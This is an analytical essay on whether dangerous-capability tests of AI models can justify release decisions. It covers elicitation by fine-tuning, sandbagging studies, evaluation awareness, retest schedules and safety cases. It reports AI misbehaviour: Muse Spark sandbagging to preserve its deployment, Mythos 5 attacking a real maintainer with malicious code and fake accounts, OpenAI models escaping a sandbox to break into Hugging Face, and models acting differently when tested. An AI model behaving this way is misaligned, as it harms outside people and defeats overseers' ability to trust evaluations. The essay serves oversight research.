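Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. One is to estimate the most that people could get out of the model, as in the comparison of contractors with lone-wolf terrorists. The other is to find out whether something in real use would unlock better performance than the model showed in the test. Prompting by a skilled team can serve the first purpose without serving the second.

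For the second purpose, a developer that only prompts a helpful-only model has to list what might have held the model back and explain why each factor did not. Helpful-only training probably removes an aversion to harmful tasks, because the aversion would show up often during that training. But sandbagging might appear only on the few tasks that matter most, so the training could fail to remove it.

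The developer can still argue that sandbagging is unlikely. The model may be unable to work out that a low score would benefit it. Its scores may fit the trend from earlier models and show no pattern of failing easy tasks while passing hard ones. Redwood Research notes that underperformance on a few tasks stands out, while underperformance on many is more likely to be corrected by ordinary training. This argument is weakest for unusual abilities, where nobody knows what score to expect.

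When Redwood Research published its analysis, its author did not think models were capable of targeted sandbagging. That no longer holds for every model. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research tested Meta's Muse Spark and found that it recognised tests, took covert actions and sandbagged to preserve its deployment. A developer that wants to rely on prompting now has to supply evidence about its own model.

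### When fine-tuning justifies an upper bound

If the developer writes 100 new hacking tasks with worked solutions, trains the model on them and finds that it still fails all 520 tests, the case that the model lacks the ability is much stronger. Redwood Research describes the conditions under which such a result puts an upper limit on what the model can do.

The training tasks must resemble the test tasks closely enough that a model which would underperform on the test would also underperform in training. Randomly dividing tasks between the two sets helps when there are many tasks. With only ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, the most important one might appear only in the test. The model could underperform on that task alone, and training would never correct it. Developers sometimes make the two sets differ on purpose, to uncover an ability without teaching it,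 but this creates the same risk.

Training must also penalise underperformance. Example solutions written by people have to be at least as good as what the model could do by itself. Otherwise, the model may score worse by imitating people than by using its own methods. In one set of research tasks, for example, AI agents called the scoring tool about eight times as often as human experts did, so a human demonstration would have taught them a different way of working. A person can compensate by spending a week demonstrating something an agent does in five minutes, but this stops working once a model is far better than people at the task.

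In hacking, that limit may not be far off. Mythos Preview completed 73% of the Institute's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Testers can switch to reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different approaches and training rewards those that score well, so testers only need to recognise a good result. A model might avoid the approaches that would reveal its ability, but overseers can tell it to try a particular one and check that it did.

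Finally, the training has to work. Redwood Research expects that it often would, because "do not underperform" is a simple rule that a model could learn from few examples, much as developers can remove refusals this way. But training penalizes a model only slightly if it rarely underperforms, so the habit may survive. An ability acquired over weeks of use might not appear in short training tasks. A very advanced model might also interfere with its own training, although Redwood Research treats this as speculative.

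### Experiments with hidden abilities

Testers can check these conditions on models whose hidden abilities they know. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models for this purpose, training each one to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password and compared the result with the performance the password unlocked.

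On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer contains little information. Training on one part of a subject also tended to recover performance on the rest. When the researchers had only poor demonstrations but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning usually still recovered most of the ability.

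Fine-tuning did not always recover the model's full performance. With demonstrations from a weaker model, performance stayed below the true level no matter how many the researchers used. On a task that involved explaining mistakes in code, even good demonstrations did not fully restore performance. Testers who used the fine-tuned score as an upper bound in these cases would have set the bound too low.

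In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made the hidden abilities harder to recover. Prompting still worked on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task only fine-tuning recovered the ability from their most resistant models. They recommend fine-tuning whenever testers have the necessary access.

The UK AI Security Institute, with FAR.AI and Anthropic, then tested whether people could detect sandbagging (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test. The other three did not sandbag but could have harmless quirks, such as switching languages, that might cause false alarms. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models.

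In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Random guessing with a coin toss would have got 2.5 right on average.

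These numbers are too small to estimate a detection rate. Finding one of two sandbaggers is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%, at 95% confidence, so Taylor and colleagues offer no statistical guarantees. But the exercise shows that skilled people can spend weeks of working time on five models and reach the wrong conclusion about most of them.

Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagger, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. A regulator might not need that proof. If the hacking model completed 40 of the 520 tasks after training on one worked solution, its earlier score of zero would no longer support release, whether it had hidden the ability or learned it quickly.

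Neither training on other tasks nor training the models only to stop refusing reliably removed sandbagging. The demonstrations had to come from the task on which the model was underperforming, as Redwood Research's analysis would suggest. Testers therefore have an advantage if they are allowed to train the model and have a correct example of the dangerous task. An outside evaluator who can only send requests is in the same position as the second team in the first phase, or a worse one, because that team could also look inside the models.

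Taylor and colleagues warn that their results may overstate how well training works against sandbagging. One team had built the underperformance into its models, and a model that developed its own reasons to underperform might resist training more. All the sandbagging models came from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the tests had clear right answers. On the other hand, training the models directly to underperform left no written reasoning about sandbagging for the testers to find, so some real cases might be easier to catch. For now, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the test task before measuring a dangerous ability.

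### How often models recognise tests

A test can mislead even when a model isn't hiding an ability, because the model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test transcript as more likely to come from a test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and 92% for the human comparison group.

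Anthropic has since reported whether recognizing a test affects what its models do. It uses interpretability tools to examine a model's internal activity during an automated audit, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

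*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic's published document on the model's testing. The card includes little information about whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and cheema argues that readers therefore cannot tell how far to discount the alignment results.

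To estimate the size of the discount, suppose a model recognises 43% of safety tests and always behaves well when it does. If it passed all 520 tests, only about 296 of them would be informative, and the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour would rise from 0.57% to about 1%. If it recognised 95% of the tests, only 26 would be informative, and the bound would be about 11%. The bound would be higher still if the model recognised the most revealing tests more easily than the others.

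Recognizing a test can also make a model look less safe. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that some models comply more readily with harmful requests when they detect a test, because there appear to be no real consequences. The researchers located activity associated with test awareness inside several models, then increased or reduced it and measured how performance on safety tasks changed. Such measurements could show whether test awareness raises or lowers a model's safety results, and by how much.

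Training seems to make models more aware of being tested, even when developers try to avoid this. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a short training run meant to reduce scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The researchers had removed every example that mentioned being tested, but the model still mentioned it more often as training went on. The speaker expects the same at any company that trains models by reinforcement learning.

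Reading a model's written reasoning does not solve the problem. According to the post that reported the Muse Spark result, interpretability tools showed that Anthropic's Mythos recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any trace of this in its reasoning. The post also reports that METR, in its review of an Anthropic risk report, named evaluation awareness as its main concern about the alignment assessment of Opus 4.6. METR gave "Uncertain" as its level of agreement with the claim that the model cannot hide misaligned goals.

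### The Institute's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was running hacking exercises in which models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the conditions were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations.

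In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

The Institute replayed the situation in a simulation with no internet connection. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, gave the model increasing amounts of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They measured what the model did when it resumed the task, and separately asked it whether an attack would harm someone. With about four pieces of information, it usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but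 even with 16 it attacked in every observed run. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. A safety evaluation that only asked these models questions would have produced reassuring answers about an action they went on to take. The result depended somewhat on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answer and action was clear in three models.

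Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also examined the reasons models gave for not going through with an attack.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
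| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither zero is strong evidence of good behaviour. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks on outsiders, and mostly held back because it met or predicted practical difficulties. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that similar models might attack more often where attacking is easier. OpenAI's next two models in the table were more capable and did attack more often.

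Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to recognise an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in one in only 2% of runs, but identified the purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the newer models' lower attack rates to better alignment, because greater awareness of being tested could also explain them.

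GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might have attacked less in a real exercise, with real victims, than it did in the test. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. But in July, Mythos 5 had called its target simulated when it was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model says it is in one.

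### Whether tests of capable agents are either dangerous or uninformative

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argued that governments should not rely on safety tests for long-term planning agents. Developers train these agents to choose whatever actions will earn the most reward over a long period. A sufficiently capable agent could earn more reward by taking control of the process that delivers it, and people who might switch the agent off would be an obstacle to this.

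Cohen and colleagues argue that a test is itself dangerous if it gives the agent a real chance to escape human control. If it doesn't, a capable agent may recognise that misbehaving would gain it nothing and could get it shut down or retrained, so it behaves well whatever it would do later. Testers therefore learn almost nothing when it passes. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

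The July incident resembles both halves of the dilemma. Because Mythos 5 had open internet access, the Institute learned what it would do to real people, but only by exposing them to it. The replay was safe, but the researchers could not tell from it whether the newer models had improved.

Today's models do not fully fit the argument, though. It assumes that an agent behaves well in a test because it has a long-term plan to protect, but Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably trying too hard to complete its assigned task. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its surroundings were fake, yet it still attacked in a third of runs. A simulation can expose such a model, so some tests are still both safe and informative. The dilemma applies when a model passes a test, and it grows stronger as models get better at recognising tests.

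A test may also be too short. Duvenaud mentions the view that the hard part of a large attack is waiting long enough before striking. An agent that intended to wait would pass any test that ended before it planned to strike.

Training-based elicitation partly addresses this problem because it depends less on the agent's cooperation. Testers can train a copy of the model to attempt the dangerous task in a sealed environment and see how far it gets. If it still fails, and the conditions for fine-tuning hold, the developer has evidence that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried, so the agent's intentions matter much less. But training changes the model, so success shows only what the copy can do and is little evidence of what the original would choose to do. For agents that are plainly capable of the harm, which are the ones Cohen and colleagues have in mind, this kind of test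 would clearly show that capability, which would be a reason not to release them.

Evidence from inside a model could help testers judge its intentions. If they suppress the internal signs of test awareness and the model still behaves well, its good behaviour is less likely to be a response to being tested. A system card from Anthropic includes an experiment of this type. The auditing exercise gives reason for caution, because the internal detectors correctly flagged one sandbagger but also raised false alarms over harmless quirks, and the testers found it hard to know when to trust them. Suppression may also be incomplete, and a model that behaves well only because some awareness remains would look the same as one that would behave well without it.

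In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) show where each kind of evidence fits by writing the probability that a model causes an unacceptable outcome by scheming as the product of three probabilities: that it can scheme, that it will if it can, and that its scheming leads to the outcome. If those were 50%, 10% and 2%, the product would be 0.1%. They use the formula to organise the argument, and expect that actual numbers would be badly calibrated with current methods.

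An inability argument tries to show that the first or last of these probabilities is small. Failed tests can support it while models are weak, and fine-tuning strengthens that support. Once a model can clearly scheme, the first probability is close to one. Balesni and colleagues considered the science of alignment too immature for a safety case to rest mainly on the second being small. The developer would then have to show that the model lacks the ability to do serious damage, or that monitoring and restrictions would stop it even if it tried to get around them. Balesni and colleagues found that developers had not yet confidently met many of the assumptions behind each of these arguments.

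## Whether a test result stays valid after release

Suppose the developer trains the hacking model on worked solutions, the model still fails all 520 tasks, and the regulator accepts that on the day of the test the model lacked the ability. The regulator's decision has to hold for as long as people use the model.

### What can change after a clean test

People can learn to get more out of a model even when the model itself doesn't change. Outsiders write better prompts and tools, as Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo, and customers find new uses. A model that failed at a task on its own might succeed once someone connects it to a web browser and a second model that checks its work.

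Further training can change a model much more. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and describes it on the Kimi blog as its earlier model K3 with substantially more training. Moonshot tested both models on exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%. A regulator who had cleared K3 and assumed that the result covered later versions would have greatly underestimated K3.1 Pro's ability to exploit such flaws.

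A general benchmark might not have revealed the problem. On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, the score rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%. A rule that waived new hacking tests for any successor scoring within ten points of the old model on that benchmark would have exempted K3.1 Pro.

Cheaper computation matters because the same money buys more attempts. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a September 2026 analysis by Roodman and Bye for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of 13 each year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a different model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

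Suppose an attack succeeds once in every 1,000 tries, and an attacker can afford 100 tries. The chance of at least one success is about 10%. If the price per try falls 13-fold, the same money buys 1,300 tries and the chance rises to 73%. This can happen even if the developer measured the success rate correctly and that rate has not changed.

Nobody has shown that hacking gets cheaper at this rate. Roodman and Bye estimated how fast costs fell on tests of mathematics, science and games, and their results ranged from seven-fold a year for some games to 19-fold for mathematics. Earlier estimates varied even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. The attacker's chance after a year would be 91% at the faster rate and 28% at the slower one.

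### Safety margins and retest dates

Developers usually allow for such changes by keeping a safety margin and retesting periodically. The margin is adequate if the ability can't grow beyond it before the next test.

Suppose testers estimate that a successful attack with the best available AI would cost $1 million in computation, and the regulator considers a cost of $10,000 dangerous because many more attackers could afford it. The margin is a factor of 100. The regulator allows the release and orders a retest after 18 months. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, it will reach $10,000 after about 22 months, so the retest will happen before the cost becomes dangerous.

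But Roodman and Bye found that the fall is fastest when a level of performance is new, starting at 75-fold a year and slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Regulators most need to watch dangerous abilities that have only just come within reach, so the average rate could understate how fast the fall is for those abilities.

| How the cost falls | When it reaches $10,000 | Cost at the 18-month retest |
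|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year throughout | After 22 months | About $21,000 |
| 75-fold a year at first, slowing steadily to 4.7-fold after two years | After 16 months | About $7,000 |
| 75-fold a year throughout | After 13 months | About $1,500 |

With the faster rates, the regulator would discover the danger between two and five months late. A retest after 12 months would be early enough in all three cases, but in the last case it would leave less than a month to run the tests and act on the results. The retest would also have to cover new models, since retesting only the original would miss a cheaper competing model.

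Abilities can also jump. Anthropic tracks its models with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's best score rose by 15.7 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview followed two months later and scored about 8 points higher. If a regulator had set a margin of 8 points and scheduled a retest after six months, the margin would have been just enough at the earlier rate, but Mythos Preview would have used it up four months before the retest.

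The jump did not carry over to every later model. A reader's comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's finding that its next model, Opus 4.7, scored only about one point above the old trend. The regulator's margin would still have failed, because it has to hold for the most capable model a developer offers.

Even a long-standing growth rate can change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in one two-year period as in the two years before. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress about doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. If so, a regulator who applied the industry's growth rate to a single company could have been wrong by a factor of two.

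It is also hard to say how large an 8-point margin is. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those on a thermometer. Eight points could be a small improvement at one level and a large one at another. The cost of a successful attack is easier to interpret but would be much harder to measure.

### Using training computation to trigger a retest

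A regulator could avoid fixed dates by requiring a retest whenever a developer uses more than a set amount of computation to train a model. Developers know how much computation they have used before they begin testing, and SB 53 already uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some of the most capable models anywhere, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the disclosure to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. None of those models would have reached a retest threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic's largest models probably used more.

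McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and Anthropic has recommended a computation threshold of 10²⁵ since June. The lower threshold would cover more models, but it would also go out of date. If the computation needed to produce the same ability fell by two-thirds each year, that would offset a tenfold reduction in the threshold in about two years. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would not let the Commerce Department lower its threshold to keep up.

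Whether a retest is required could instead depend on how much computation was used to train a new model compared with the last one tested. This rule would miss improvements from better methods. Its effect would also depend on whether it counted all of training or only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives figures that show how much can change afterwards. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had the same loss, and scored 127 and 142.5.

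These figures come from a debate about slowing AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies set common limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage adds Anthropic's objections that developers could change the figure by adjusting their training or the evaluation format, and that a limit on loss could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

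Anthropic would also measure overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Regulators would then need test results to decide when to order a test, which removes the main advantage of using computation to make that decision. A large increase in computation is still a good reason to retest, but the lack of such an increase is a poor reason to skip a retest.

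### Whether warning signs appear early enough

Developers can also watch for milder abilities that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. For example, the hacking model might learn to find security flaws before it could exploit them. Developers would then treat finding flaws as the signal to stop and test more thoroughly.

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how quickly testers would notice that an AI system had crossed a danger threshold. It places danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. The testers' estimate is the highest level any test has detected. A system always fails tests for levels it has not reached, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

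If the tests detect danger at a constant rate of *k* per unit of the scale, a system *d* units past the threshold escapes detection with probability e^(−*kd*). Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other, and their results correspond to *k* of about 2 and 0.5. A system one unit past the threshold would escape the stronger tests 14% of the time and the weaker ones 61%. If danger rises by one unit with each step of AI progress, testers notice that the threshold has been crossed after an average of 0.5 steps with the stronger tests and 1.5 with the weaker ones.

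Those results assume that testing is equally good at every level. Bova and colleagues then reduce the detection rate to 0.1 above level 6, to represent testers who have run out of money to develop harder tests. The weaker set then misses the crossing completely 40% of the time, up from just under 10%. If the threshold lies well beyond the range that testers cover properly, both sets miss it more than 80% of the time. A developer would be in this position if it had good tests of a model's ability to find flaws but poor tests of its ability to exploit them.

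Testing only at the dangerous end of the scale would create another problem, because evaluators would get no warning as models approached it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers. Their numbers are illustrative, and they explain that real detection rates are hard to infer from published evaluations.

Their model also assumes that all dangers lie on a single scale, so a milder ability always appears before a more severe one. It can therefore show how quickly testers would notice a warning, but not whether there would be one. An AI system might learn both abilities at almost the same time, or learn the more severe one without the milder one.

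Moonshot's experience gives some support to the assumption. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports, based on the company's account, that its engineers had not set out to teach the model to hack, but that the model's ability to exploit flaws rose steadily during training. Anyone testing the model throughout training would have had a warning, while outsiders who saw only the released versions would have seen a jump from 33.3% to 81%.

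Few forecasts are public, and some have been too low and others too high. The earlier trend in Anthropic's scores did not indicate the jump that came with Mythos Preview. But experts expected AI to help novices in the laboratory trial far more than it did.

A warning can also come too late to be useful. Opus 4.6 got halfway through the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack on average, and Mythos Preview sometimes finished it. A developer that took the Opus 4.6 result as its warning would have had about two months to prepare.

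### Models that developers cannot withdraw

Retests and warnings help only if someone can act on them. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it, limit it to trusted customers or switch it off. If the developer retests every three months and needs a month to respond, people could use a dangerous ability for about four months at most, provided the retest detects it. Some harm may occur in that time, but the regulator can accept a smaller safety margin because the developer can still correct a mistake.

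The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numerical values that make up the model, so anyone can download it, run it, train it further and remove its safeguards. If a later test reveals a danger, the developer can't recall the copies. The margin therefore has to allow for every improvement that people might make while copies remain in use. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, the margin would have to be a factor of about 370,000 to last five years. Even at 4.7-fold a year, it would have to be about 2,300.

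Before publishing K3.1 Pro's weights, Moonshot tried to reduce the danger by removing security-related material from two stages of training while keeping the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the program itself, and had three attempts to take control.

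Maier reports that a version trained with the material Moonshot left out solved 90.5% of these tasks, compared with 81% for the released model. Leaving it out therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Other developers rarely publish such a comparison, and this one was not a negative result. An attacker who has the weights can also make more than three attempts, or train the model on the kind of material that Moonshot left out.

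Moonshot defended the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, so publishing it would not extend what AI could do in hacking. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives this claim some support. On three new simulated networks, K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

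The comparison leaves out that Anthropic can restrict Mythos 5 if it proves more dangerous than expected, whereas Moonshot can do nothing about copies of K3.1 Pro. The standard also loosens whenever closed models improve, regardless of the absolute danger. Moonshot's case is stronger when it compares K3.1 Pro with models that are already open. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so withholding K3.1 Pro would not have kept this level of ability from attackers.

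Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for example by checking old software that rarely gets a security review. If defenders repair flaws faster than attackers learn to use the model, an open-weight model could become less dangerous over time. This is less likely for biological weapons, since the human body can't be updated like software.

Withdrawing a hosted model also has a limited effect if other models are close behind. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the lag in general ability at a year or less, even for open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. Withdrawing a model may therefore only give others time to strengthen their defences.

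### Harm before release

A rule that applies only at release assumes that a model can do little damage before then. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, responsible for much of the activity, was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it was running routine tests of the models' hacking abilities. The models worked as agents in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. Without OpenAI intending it, they exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal software system, got online and broke into Hugging Face to try to solve the test tasks.

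Agents had used the same internal system to communicate with one another in May, and in early July they compromised it, causing an outage. These warning signs were milder versions of what followed, but they did not lead OpenAI to secure the test environment in time. The early-warning approach depends on such signs appearing and on people recognising them and acting on them.

A requirement to show safety before release would not have applied to the internal research model. McCandlish says relying on the 10²⁶ threshold also left the incident outside regulation. OpenAI is not the only company with strong unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese news report, describes three internal Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The last scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

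Companies can use models for their own research long before releasing them to customers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, notes that an unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The August report covered events only up to 15 July, so a regulator who relied on it could have been a month behind when it was published.

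The SAFE AI Act would address part of this problem by requiring tests before internal use. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, in which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. This is sound practice for eliciting capabilities, but OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. Steps that make a negative result more convincing can therefore make the test more dangerous.

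Before such a test, a regulator cannot ask for proof that the model lacks the ability, because that is what the test is meant to find out. It can ask for evidence about containment, such as whether the environment has any route to the internet and whether monitoring stays on when the model's refusals are off. OpenAI concluded that its security controls must work independently, so that a model that defeats one still faces the rest.

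## Whether failing the test tasks means the model cannot cause the harm

Even if testers have elicited the hacking model's full ability and retest it on schedule, its 520 failures show only that it failed test tasks. The regulator wants to know whether the model could help someone break into a real company's network. To argue from the test failures that it couldn't, the developer needs a safety case, which rests partly on assumptions that no test result can support.

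### The premises of an inability argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is like showing that the robber is an infant, while a control argument is like showing that he is in jail. An inability argument therefore has to hold even if the developer removed every restriction and published the model for anyone to download.

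The standard version has six premises:

1. A red team, which plays the part of the attackers, has identified the strategies by which people or the model itself could cause the harm.
2. If the model cannot do the proxy tasks, it cannot carry out those strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the model's ability at those tasks.
5. The model will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as the approval lasts, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
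6. The red team is nearly as good at finding harmful strategies as real users and the model are.

Fine-tuning and retesting the hacking model would support the premises about elicitation and later change. Neither would show that the red team had found the important strategies or that the proxy tasks were the right ones.

One of the sample proxies that Clymer and colleagues give is whether a model can open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. The task stands in for a feared strategy in which the model earns money to survive and copy itself on the internet. A model that can't open the account might still earn money in another way, such as stealing cryptocurrency, so its failure would be weak evidence that it can't carry out the strategy.

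Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over the period of use. A developer would find it hard to be that sure of all six premises. If it is 95% confident in each, and the premises are independent, it can be only about 74% confident that all six are true. To be 99.9% confident in all six, it would need to be about 99.98% confident in each. If any premise is false, the tests no longer show that the model is harmless, though it may be harmless for some other reason.

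### A template for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a developer would have to write for a model like the one in the example. The developer starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides it into risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the model helps a person with no security training find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.

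For each risk model, the developer chooses proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver hacks into a system to find a hidden string of characters. The developer measures how people at different skill levels perform, then checks whether an untrained person with the model's help reaches the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. If not, the developer can claim that the model gives no meaningful help with that kind of attack.

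The developer can test only the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a model that is no help with a simple attack is unlikely to be much help with a hard one. This is also the best protection against an incomplete list of risk models, because a model too weak for anything complicated is probably too weak for routes that nobody listed. Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as an example of a system that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They rate inability arguments as potentially strong for models as limited as GPT-2 but weak for more capable systems, since an AI that could automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

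Each time the developer divides a claim into parts, it must also claim that the parts leave nothing out. Goemans and colleagues assume three of these completeness claims without evidence. One is true by definition, since every attack either resembles known attacks or does not. The other two could be false, because the developer may not have considered everything that makes a proxy task adequate, or every important reason testers might underestimate the model. For the list of risk models, Goemans and colleagues suggest relying on outside experts, but warn that governments keep some attack methods secret. They also point out that commercial pressure gives evaluators a reason to pick tasks the model does badly.

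No one can list attacks that resemble nothing seen before, so the template has the developer watch for new kinds of attack after release, revise the safety case if any appear, and keep the means to take the model offline. This part of the argument depends on the developer's vigilance rather than the model's inability to cause harm, so it offers little protection once anyone can download the model. Even for a hosted model, Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could occur before the developer can react, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

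### How one missing route defeats the argument

Suppose the red team for the hacking model lists two ways into a company's network: exploiting a known software flaw and finding a new one. The 520 tasks cover both fairly, the elicitation is excellent, and the model fails every task. By the earlier estimate, 1,000 unskilled people would then manage no more than about six break-ins a year.

Suppose those 1,000 people ask the model to write emails that trick employees into revealing their passwords, and one in 20 of them gets in. That would mean 50 break-ins a year, even though every test result was correct and the model can't exploit software. Running ten times as many hacking tasks would lower the limit on the tested routes to less than one break-in a year, but it wouldn't change the number caused by the emails.

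A competent red team would think of deceptive emails, which Goemans and colleagues list as a method of attack. A route to harm that nobody has thought of is a harder problem, because the developer has no reason to suspect that its tests are incomplete.

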